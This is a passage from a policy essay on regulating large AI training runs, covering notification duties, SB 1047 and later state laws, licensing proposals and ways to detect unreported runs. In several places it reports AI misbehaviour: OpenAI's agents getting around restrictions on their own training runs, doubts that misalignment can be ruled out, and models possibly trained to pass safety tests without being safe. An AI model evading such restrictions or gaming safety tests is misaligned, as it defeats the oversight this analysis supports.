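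It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was reviewing models that had already been trained, and had seen a private version of the report and a great deal of unpublished data. A reviewer working from a training plan would know much less.

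Nobody knows how to set the margin for behaviour, because there is no agreed scale for measuring behaviour. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers report test results, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests.

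METR's reviewers had similar doubts about Anthropic's existing models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or training. A larger run is meant to produce a more capable model, which can't be assumed to have the same limits.

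## Duties to notify a government of a training run

Under a notification duty, a government learns of a large training run but gains no power to stop it, and the developer can start without waiting for a reply. (Some proposals add a waiting period, which is a separate and more expensive demand.)

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed this order on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", dual-use foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that could be good at dangerous tasks, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons.

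Companies had to keep the government informed of their ongoing and planned training, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights against attack. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if they did not plan to train anything on it.

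Until the secretary chose other thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The example cluster is exactly at that threshold because it has 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second.

The drafting was slightly careless. The duty covered planned training, but the threshold applied to a model that "was trained" with a certain amount of compute, so a company that had not yet started training could have argued that it had no such model to report.

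The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make sure that American industry can supply the country's defence. It includes a power to demand information for studies of what industry can do. Biden could use this power without a new law from Congress, but the government had to justify the reports as a matter of defence supply. The Commerce Department later wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that it needed to know whether to stimulate the development of these models, whether they were reliable enough to put in military equipment, and how to prepare for enemies using them. It hardly mentioned accidents at the developer.

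The Federation of American Scientists warned in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* that a court might strike down this use of the Act, or that the next administration might abandon the reporting. The next administration did so before any court ruled against it.

### The survey and the proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before its deadline, the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to companies it thought were developing or planning such models. The Defense Production Act makes the answers confidential, so outsiders don't know what the companies reported. They may have had few runs to report. Eight months later, the department noted that the 10^26 threshold was still above "all or virtually all models in use".

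In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to turn the survey into a regular duty. The rule fixed the drafting problem by attaching the duty to the run itself. Any American company or person conducting a run of more than 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months, would have had to report it by email every quarter. The department would then have sent questions about the training, the weights, security and test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

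The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster. The order had counted only machines in a single data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. The department raised the speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second but no longer required the machines to be in one data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting a cluster by splitting it between two data centres joined by a fast enough link.

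The department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that averages about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's time. Even at $200 an hour, compliance would cost the whole industry $1 million a year, less than 1% of the lowest cost estimate for the example run.

The quarterly schedule was the weak point because it would have let a developer legally avoid giving advance notice. If a developer had decided on April 16, a day after the spring deadline, to start the 29-day example run on May 1, the run would have ended on May 30, and the first notice would not have been due until July 15. If the department had sent its questions that same day, the answers could have arrived in mid-August. Most developers probably plan runs of this size more than two weeks ahead, so most notices would have come in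 time. A requirement to report at least 30 days before the start would have prevented deliberate avoidance.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. The proposed rule was still unfinished when AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) summarised it in November 2024, and the department seems never to have finished it. Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme in June 2026, did not restore the duty.

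Trump's revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act or the 2012 order that gives the department its power to send surveys. A later president could therefore probably restart the reporting without Congress, and the next could stop it again. Developers can't plan for a duty that may change with each president, and a government can't build up much of a record from it. Both are good reasons to put the duty in a statute.

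### The European Union's two-week notice

Article 52 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the Act's test for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets the test once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must give notice without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the test or the developer learns that it will.

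The second half of that deadline can make the notice due earlier. The example run would pass 10^25 FLOP on its third day, so a developer that could wait until then would have until about day 17 to send its notice. But a developer that follows the Commission's guidance and estimates its compute before pretraining knows before the run starts that its model will pass the threshold, and the two weeks begin then. If it makes the estimate a month ahead, it must notify the Commission before the run starts. If it makes the estimate on the last possible day, the notice can still arrive nearly halfway through the run.

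The developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to continue. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If it doesn't persuade the Commission, it takes on further duties to assess and reduce the risks. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, whereas the American rule would not have made any information public.

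The two schemes would have missed different runs. The European threshold counts all the compute used to train a model, so a developer can't avoid it by stopping a run just below the threshold and resuming later. The American proposal applied to any single run of more than 10^26 operations, and it was not clear whether a resumed run counted as a new one. The European duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, so they would probably not have covered the unreleased research model in the Hugging Face incident. The American proposal made no exception for unreleased models.

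### What a useful notice would contain

A government learns little from a notice that gives only a date and a number of operations, beyond the fact that a training run is planned. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) considers what else a developer could share. It starts from a promise 16 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their frontier models "before and during training" where appropriate, and to be open about how they did it.

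His list begins with facts about the run: the start and end dates, the expected compute, the contents of the training data, and the location, owner, power source and capacity of the cluster. The developer would also forecast how capable the model will be and whether it will approach any of the company's own danger thresholds. Finally, the developer would describe its plans for watching for surprises during training and protecting the run from spies and saboteurs, and say who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

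Belfield points out that a government can check several of these items against one another. Suppose a developer reports a run of 10^26 FLOP that will occupy all 100,000 chips of the example cluster for 60 days. At 40% of peak speed, the cluster would perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. The chips may be running at only 19% of peak speed, they may also be doing other work, or the run may be twice as big as reported. A rate of 19% is within the range that Denain and Wu assumed for the Chinese companies. The regulator can find this discrepancy with simple arithmetic and ask the developer to explain it.

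The testing plan is probably more useful than the forecast of capabilities, which is the least reliable item on the list. If OpenAI had told a government months in advance that it would allow six weeks for testing GPT-4o, someone could have asked why it then rushed the tests.

Given the incidents of 2026, a developer could also say whether it will give the model tools or a network connection during reinforcement learning, and whether it will monitor every such run. Belfield's item on watching for surprises is similar, but he mainly had in mind a model turning out more capable than expected, and he wrote more than a year before OpenAI's agents got around the restrictions on their own training runs.

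Another omission is how much AI contributes to developing new models. PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a proposal in October 2026 that would make major developers disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI for this. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the proposal as a way to give the federal government a closer look while a new federal task force works out how the government should deal with developers.

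ARI's broader plan from August 2026, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, describes how such disclosure could work. It would apply to developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential reports every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a major change, much as listed companies report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The reports would give the share of compute that goes to AI working on its own and the share of that work that a person checks. ARI prefers figures like these, which an auditor can verify, to a developer's estimate of how many hours of human research its AI has replaced.

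Notices of training runs are only useful if there is time to read them. If AI shortens the path from one model to the next, a six-month plan can be out of date in two months, and a regulator would want to know about the faster pace before choosing how often to ask for notices. Defining a major change is difficult. ARI leaves the details to regulators, and developers whose methods change every week will find it hard to say which changes were major.

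In September 2026, two Democratic and two Republican U.S. senators introduced a transparency bill that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce against certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

### What the government gets, and what could go wrong

The most practical benefit of notification is time to prepare. Belfield notes that until recently a government might first hear of a powerful new model from the company's blog. With a few months' warning, government testers could have staff free when the model is ready, which might get it released sooner. Security agencies could help protect the cluster during training, as the weights become valuable. Belfield also thinks governments with some warning would be less likely to panic. The sudden suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 makes that worth taking seriously, though it followed a discovery about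 the model's safeguards that would not have been in a notice of a training run.

A notice also creates a record, so officials can later compare what a company said it would do with what it did, including for models it never released.

Companies object that the information is commercially sensitive. A competitor that knew the dates and compute of a run could estimate its cost, guess the model's release date and change its own launch date in response. Belfield would therefore publish some items and give others only to a government. The American rule would have kept everything confidential, and ARI would exempt its reports from freedom-of-information requests, with public summaries only on safety, testing and oversight. Confidentiality addresses the concern about competitors well, but it requires the public to trust officials to read the reports. The public can't tell whether anyone read the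 reports made under Executive Order 14110.

Leaks are a more serious problem. A file listing where every frontier run in the country takes place and how each company guards its weights would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. Belfield suggests that companies publish only whether their security is good enough and give the details to trusted governments. This would prevent careless publication, but somebody could still steal the details by breaking into the government's computers. The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. The same document told companies to send their first notices to an email address. A regulator could reduce the risk by leaving the security details at the company and sending an inspector to read them there.

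He also argues that a cluster's location will be hard to hide anyway, because clusters are becoming so big and anyone can see their power plants in satellite pictures. This seems right. His further claim that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for a frontier training run has held up less well. OpenAI had the use of 1.9 gigawatts of chips at the end of 2025, and it spent about half of its computing that year on serving users. A spy or regulator who knows where the chips are can therefore no longer infer what they are being used for.

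The objection that notices will go unread is the hardest to answer, because a notification duty by definition gives the government no new power to act on what it learns. Suppose a developer reports that its next model will probably be able to break into hospital computer systems, and that it has scheduled three days of testing. The government can ask questions, offer help or complain in public, but it needs another law to do anything more. ARI would give it an emergency power to halt development, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Without such a power, the notice mostly helps a government that has already decided to prepare, and only if it has enough technical staff.

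This gives reason to expect little from notification, but it hardly justifies rejecting it, since notification takes each company about two months of one employee's time. The worst outcome is probably that a legislature passes a notification duty and considers the problem solved.

### How to tell that a run went unreported

A dishonest developer could withhold the notice, so a government needs another way to learn about runs. Hardware is the obvious place to start, since a run of 10^26 FLOP needs many chips and a lot of electricity. It was therefore sensible for Executive Order 14110 to require reports on clusters as well as on training. If a registered cluster belongs to a company that has never reported a run, an official can ask what the cluster is for.

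However, the register would have had a gap. A cluster with half the threshold capacity, running at 40% of peak speed, could finish the example run in 58 days without having to be reported. A cluster with a tenth of the threshold capacity, or about 10,000 H100-class chips, would need 289 days. This is slightly longer than nine months, after which Epoch AI thinks a run stops making economic sense. Lowering the cluster threshold to 10^19 operations per second would therefore close most of the gap, but many more than 15 companies would then have to report.

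Cloud companies could provide a second source of information. Section 4.2 also required the commerce secretary to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer that used their chips to train a large model, and identify the training run. Foreign firms reselling American cloud services would have had to pass on the same details. Extending these rules to American customers would give the government an independent check on OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their hardware, but not on developers that own their data centres. Cloud companies can also see how many chips a customer uses more easily than what the customer does with them.

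Detection from outside is limited mainly because it can't distinguish training from other uses of the same chips. Satellite pictures and electricity bills would not show that OpenAI had moved 6% of its chips, enough for the example run, from serving users to training a new model. A government can probably find a large unreported cluster, but it is unlikely to find one extra run at a company it already knows has more than a million chips.

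The government needs evidence from inside the company to detect a run that the company hasn't reported. Dean and Larsen's proposed logs of every computing job would show the run if the company labelled it honestly and an auditor checked. Employees would also know about the run, and ARI proposes giving legal protection to those who report violations and letting their reports trigger an inspection. ARI would also punish companies that knowingly file false reports or fail to keep the required records, but protect those that correct honest mistakes. It would never punish a company simply for what it truthfully reports, because a company that expects trouble from telling the truth has a reason not to report. The American proposal's quarterly confirmations would also have helped, because a company hiding a run would have had to lie in writing rather than just not send an email.

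A regulator would learn of some runs only when the developer released the model. Outsiders can often estimate a released model's training compute, as Epoch AI did for Grok 4, and the regulator could then check whether the developer had filed a notice. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if the developer never reported it, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This should deter companies that plan to sell their models in Europe from failing to notify. It does nothing about a model that a developer trains in secret and keeps for its own use, which is the kind a government would most want to know about beforehand.

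## Duties to assess risk before training

A duty to assess risk requires a developer to examine a planned run and record its reasons before starting. The developer then doesn't need anyone's permission to proceed, just as the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) leaves an agency free to decide once it has done its study. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that came close to creating such a duty for AI developers, but the governor vetoed it.

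### The proposals of 2023

Shevlane and colleagues used the term "training risk assessment" for a study based on tests of a developer's earlier and smaller models. They also suggested that developers have other useful work ready for the chips and avoid promising customers or investors a particular model by a particular date, so that a run is easier to delay if the results are worrying. The second suggestion addresses the kind of pressure that seems to have hurried OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o.

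Anderljung and colleagues proposed that a developer could make the start of a run conditional on meeting certain safety and security milestones, or plan more frequent tests during the run. Extra tests are a good response to an uncertain forecast because they are useful even if the forecast is wrong.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on what leading AI companies should do. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied. Forty-eight of those (94%) agreed that companies should assess risks before training, 40 of them strongly, and three disagreed.

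This support is weaker than it sounds. The experts tended to agree with everything, and average support across the 50 listed practices was 85%. The survey team thought its short, general statements had probably raised agreement. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and the team acknowledged that its list of experts probably favoured people it already knew. Anderljung co-wrote the survey and both 2023 proposals, so the three papers are not independent.

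While 78% of the experts strongly agreed that companies should assess risks before training, only 37% strongly agreed that companies should register large runs with a government. Registration is cheaper and relies less on the developer's forecasts, so the experts apparently had another concern. Schuett and colleagues guessed that the experts weren't sure which government body should receive the information. The team also found no public sign that any company was assessing risks before training, though several already did so before release.

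### How California's bill changed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in February of that year, and it became the best-known attempt to impose such a duty. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and later versions added the condition that the computing cost more than $100 million. The example run is almost exactly at both limits.

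At first, a developer had to determine before training whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage through a cyberattack. A developer that couldn't rule this out could still train the model, but had to meet further conditions first.

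Under the bill, a developer could make this determination without a model to test. It could treat a new model as safe if the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than one already known to be harmless, and would be no more capable in general. This rule is sensible but would rarely help at the frontier, because few developers spend over $100 million on a model that is worse than an existing one.

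In April, the Senate changed "shall" to "may", which made the determination an optional claim to an exemption. The developer had to certify the claim under penalty of perjury. A developer that made an honest mistake could report it within 30 days of finishing training and stop using the model until it met the other conditions.

Before training, developers without the exemption had to protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down, and write a safety protocol that specified which tests and results would show the model was safe. They could not start the run if an unreasonable risk of serious harm remained.

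In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) recommended removing the exemption. The committee thought it confusing to ask developers to assess a model that didn't exist yet. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which complained of a "perpetual catch-22" in which developers had to train a model to learn whether it was safe, but could not train it until they knew.

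The Chamber was right that nobody could make the determination with confidence for a frontier model, but wrong that this stopped anyone from training. The exemption had been optional since April, so a developer could meet the other conditions instead. The complaint applies better to the April duty to refrain from starting a risky run, which also disappeared. The committee had found "refrain" too weak in the matching rule on release because it might only require a developer to try its best. It made the release rule a clear prohibition but included no equivalent in its list of duties before training.

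The last big changes to SB 1047 came in August. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Developers would record their specific tests before release instead of before training, because they often develop tests as they go and might not be able to specify them at the start. They would also have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance", because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm.

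| | April 2024 | June 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding before training that the model is safe | Optional, and earns an exemption | None | None |
| Tests in the protocol before training | Specific tests and the results needed | Specific tests | A testing procedure |
| Ban on starting a run that is too risky | Yes | No | No |
| Standard for the protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |

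The August change to testing was probably a mistake. The April text came close to making developers commit in advance to the results that would stop a release, which is one of the best uses of an early review. Tests change during a project, but every version already let developers modify their protocols. The bill could have required developers to keep the original list and explain any changes.

The final bill, which the California Legislature passed in late August, still required several steps before a model's first training began. The developer had to have its security, its ability to shut the model down and its protocol in place, put senior staff in charge of the protocol, and publish a redacted copy. It had to assess the model itself only later, before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The assessment requirement would have covered a developer's staff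 using a new model to write code, which the federal bill S. 2938 would not.

It would have done less about the accidents of 2026, which happened during training and testing. The protocol would have applied then, but the duty to assess the model would not yet have begun. Reinforcement learning on a model the developer had already pretrained would not have required a new protocol, only the yearly review of the existing one.

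The penalties were also weak where no harm had occurred. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or about $10 million to $21 million for the example run. A developer that only failed to write a protocol would not have faced that fine, though a court might have ordered it to comply.

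These concessions did not win over the industry. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI still opposed the bill shortly before the final vote, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI and that companies would leave California. The bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This objection to choosing models by size would apply equally to a review before release.

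### What the later state laws kept

California tried again with Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. It kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and reporting of serious incidents, but dropped the requirements that developers be able to shut down their models and undergo outside audits, as well as the ban on releasing models that are too risky.

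SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's requirement for a protocol before each new model's first training. A developer that already has a framework can begin its next training run without writing anything about that run.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027 and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is less than 1% of the cost of the example run. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, reviving an idea from SB 1047, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

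*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, advises California on how to implement SB 53. It describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving the government ways to check what they say. It highlights the choices of which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. None of these is a review of a planned training run, but more detailed frameworks could lead to one, because they could cover what a company does before it starts training. The report also advises California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. If that happened, waiting until a model is finished to review it would be harder to defend.

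### What an assessment can still change

An assessment before training is worth doing only if the developer can act on it. Shevlane and colleagues warn against changes that improve a model's test scores without fixing the underlying problem.

Filtering the training data is the clearest example of a change that is much easier to make before the run. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The resulting models had much less knowledge of the subject, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their unrelated abilities.

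The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. This resistance matters most for models with published weights, because anyone who downloads one can train it further.

The resistance has limits, however. By the usual formula, the attack used about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP:

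C = 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19

One chip of the kind in the example cluster could do that in about nine hours, for less than $30. A serious attacker could afford far more but would also have to find the text. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them in a prompt or they found with a search tool. An assessment that relies on filtering should therefore specify whether the model will be able to search the internet.

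Filtering seems to work less well for hacking. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. That doubled its failure rate, but it still scored far above its predecessor's 33%. A likely explanation is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which no developer wants to filter out, while making a pathogen depends more on specific facts. One company's score on one test can't settle this, but a reviewer should probably expect filtering to work better in biology than in computer security.

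Filtering pretraining data also takes knowledge away from people who would use it well, such as vaccine researchers. Someone has to decide before pretraining whether that loss is worth it, however poor the forecasts are. Some other choices also have to be made before the run, such as how to protect the weights and how often to test the model during training. The limits of forecasting are therefore a weaker objection to requiring an assessment than to creating a power to refuse the run.

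### What companies require of themselves

Many developers have published their own policies for managing severe risks. METR compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and identified nine elements that they tended to share. Assessment before a training run starts was not among them. Companies typically promised to test their models during training, before release and afterwards.

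Eight of the twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, also set conditions for halting development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI did not. OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, High and, above it, Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk.

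These rules apply once a company has a model to test. Testing can reveal what no forecast would have predicted, but by then the data and the basic design are fixed.

Companies can go further than their written rules, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident when it held back its largest planned run, much as Shevlane and colleagues had recommended three years earlier. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, but outsiders cannot tell from a delayed release how carefully the company examined the training run beforehand.

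### Developers as their own judges

A developer that wants to train a model is a poor judge of whether training it is too risky. The Assembly committee quoted an open letter in which current and former AI company employees wrote that companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Anderljung and colleagues also doubted that self-regulation would be enough.

The usual argument for having developers assess their own models is that nobody else knows as much about them. Shevlane and colleagues thought that outsiders could not replace a developer's own evaluations, because its researchers understand the model's design and have fuller access to it. They suggested giving the job to a safety team independent of the people building the model and reporting directly to the company's leaders. Sunk costs should distort an assessment less before training than before release,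 but the developer still expects to make money from the model, which is probably a larger source of bias.

A law can also judge the developer by other people's standards. Under the April version of SB 1047, a developer claiming the exemption had to take account of foreseeable risks, including any that a government body or the developer of a comparable model had identified by the time of release. The final bill required courts to consider whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of its peers. This comparison works well against a single careless company, but if the whole industry is careless, a poor protocol will look normal.

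The final bill required a yearly outside audit from 2026, and the auditor would have seen the unredacted protocol. The auditor's job was to check whether the developer had met the law's requirements and had good internal controls. A developer that followed every procedure could therefore have passed the audit even if its decision to train was a bad one.

Legal liability may also discourage honesty. A developer that writes down a serious risk and trains the model anyway creates evidence for anyone who later sues, so its lawyers will prefer vague language. Judge Kleinfeld expected government officials to react similarly if courts punished them for recording a preference. SB 1047 would have partly addressed this by making the rigour of a developer's investigation a factor in whether it had taken reasonable care, so a thorough search for problems would have strengthened its defence.

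A better check is to compare each assessment with what happened next, as a regulator could do with notices and forecasts. The regulator can do this without making better predictions than the developer, but only if the developer is specific, which the August amendments made less likely.

Even an honest developer could gradually mislead itself about whether its models are safe. If it abandons every plan whose small models fail the safety tests, it may end up favouring training methods that produce models that pass without being safe. Shevlane and colleagues suggest keeping some tests private so that developers can't train models to pass them, but the problem remains if the developer still learns which plans fail.

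## Proposals to require permission to train

If developers are poor judges of their own training runs, a government could require them to get a public body's approval before starting a large one. A regulator that relies on notices has to read them, build a case and intervene before it is too late. If the developer needs permission, delay holds up its own run, so it has a strong reason to answer questions quickly and in full.

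### The main designs

Many licensing proposals stop short of requiring permission to train. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework Smith cites as a bipartisan call for licensing, wanted an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. They left open whether a company would need approval for each training run. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed a narrower framework in April 2024. Developers would have had to notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, but would have needed a licence only to release it.

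The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, went further in a model bill the same year. The bill proposed a new agency that would issue permits for both training and releasing the most powerful systems, with a quick exemption for plainly limited tools such as self-driving cars.

In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes separate licences for training, data centres and applications. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP. To get one, it would have to present detailed plans for reducing risks and for shutting the system down.

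ControlAI's data-centre licence would apply above 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 100 chips like those in the example cluster. At 40% of peak speed, 100 chips would need nearly eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold for reporting clusters a thousand times higher. ControlAI's lower threshold would make it harder to split a run among many small sites, but many data centres too small to train a frontier model would also need a licence.

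The most detailed design is *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the process the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft. It would cover any run above some large compute threshold.

The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development while a new Department of Artificial Intelligence prepares to regulate it. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would cover systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. It would start immediately and end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

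| Design | Runs covered | What the developer must provide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Above 10^25 FLOP | Plans for reducing risks and shutting the system down | An independent commission with members from both parties |
| *Certified Safe* | Above a large threshold, not yet chosen | Details of the model, a timeline, a forecast of its capabilities, and proof of security and safety measures | A regulator working much as the FAA does |
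| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, after the pause | At first, 10^25 operations or more | Plans for development, and access to its computers and buildings | The new department |

It is not entirely clear how much the new department would have to approve before a training run. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a permit required for any work on advanced AI. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) describes rules requiring companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. Both descriptions can be right if the charter covers the company and the final approval covers each model. A company with a charter might then only have to file its plan before each run, and the department's rules would determine whether it had to wait for an answer.

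### How far the superintelligence ban would reach

The permanent ban may matter more than the charter. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Read literally, that could cover models already on sale. *Certified Safe* notes that by 2024 Google's Gemini Ultra had scored 90% on a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, compared with 89.8% for experts answering questions in their own fields.

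The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can automate such research. If the sponsors are right, the ban would outlaw those models regardless of the new department's judgment, leaving it few frontier models to license.

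The sponsors argue that they are holding companies to their own promises to halt development. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Temporarily Pause*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes such promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. But those promises apply only if a model becomes too dangerous, whereas the bill would stop every large run at once, including runs nobody has a particular reason to fear.

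### Who decides, and what silence means

Smith considers giving the job of reviewing training runs to one of two existing departments. The Commerce Department has experience with export controls on chips, and the Energy Department has national laboratories, powerful computers and long experience guarding nuclear secrets. Neither is an obvious fit, since most people who understand machine learning work in companies and universities.

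Political independence is harder to arrange than expertise. Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns that once a company needs government permission, technical decisions become political. For example, he says Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up the company's models. Castro was writing about approval before release, but the danger is greater before training, because there are no test results yet to embarrass an official who refuses for the wrong reasons.

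ControlAI would give the power to permit training to commissioners with staggered terms, with neither party holding more than a bare majority. Sanders and Casar would give it to a cabinet department, whose secretary answers to the president. ControlAI's design is better on this point, though a commission can still be partisan and is usually slower than a department.

In all three designs in the table, a developer that needs permission can't train if it gets no answer. ControlAI's proposal sets no deadline for deciding on a training licence, although uses of a model that closely resemble ones already licensed would be approved automatically. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill has no fixed end date, so Congress could prolong it indefinitely by withholding the department's budget, or a president could do so by never filling its posts.

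American drug law once took the opposite approach. *Certified Safe* recounts how more than 100 people died in 1937 from a medicine containing a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze. The next year, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and a company could start selling if the agency did nothing. When Frances Kelsey, an official at the agency, had doubts about thalidomide, which later proved to cause birth defects, she had to keep asking the manufacturer for more data to restart the 60-day period. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days, required clinical trials and stopped treating silence as approval.

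A law could let a developer start training if the regulator has not answered within a fixed number of days, but let the regulator halt the run later and have the weights locked away. That power would make approval by silence less dangerous for training than it was for medicines. The deadline would protect developers from an agency too short of staff to decide, but such an agency might also fail to notice a problem during the run.

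### How Certified Safe would work

Under *Certified Safe*, the 29-day example run would go through these steps:

1. The developer applies for a "Training Authorization". It describes the model, gives a timeline and estimates how the model's capabilities will develop during training.
2. The developer and regulator agree on safety and security measures, and the regulator verifies that they are in place. The run can't start until it grants the authorization.
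3. The regulator monitors the run. Meanwhile, it lists the requirements that the model must meet before release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
4. After training, the developer and regulator carry out the experiments, verify them and check the results against the list.
5. If the model passes, the regulator states the conditions for its legal release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

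For the first step, the developer could file the kind of forecast discussed earlier, and the regulator could compare it with checkpoints from the run. If the model was well above the forecast on the third day, with 90% of the computing still to come, the regulator would learn that the run was less predictable than the developer had thought. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating capabilities at checkpoints for this purpose.

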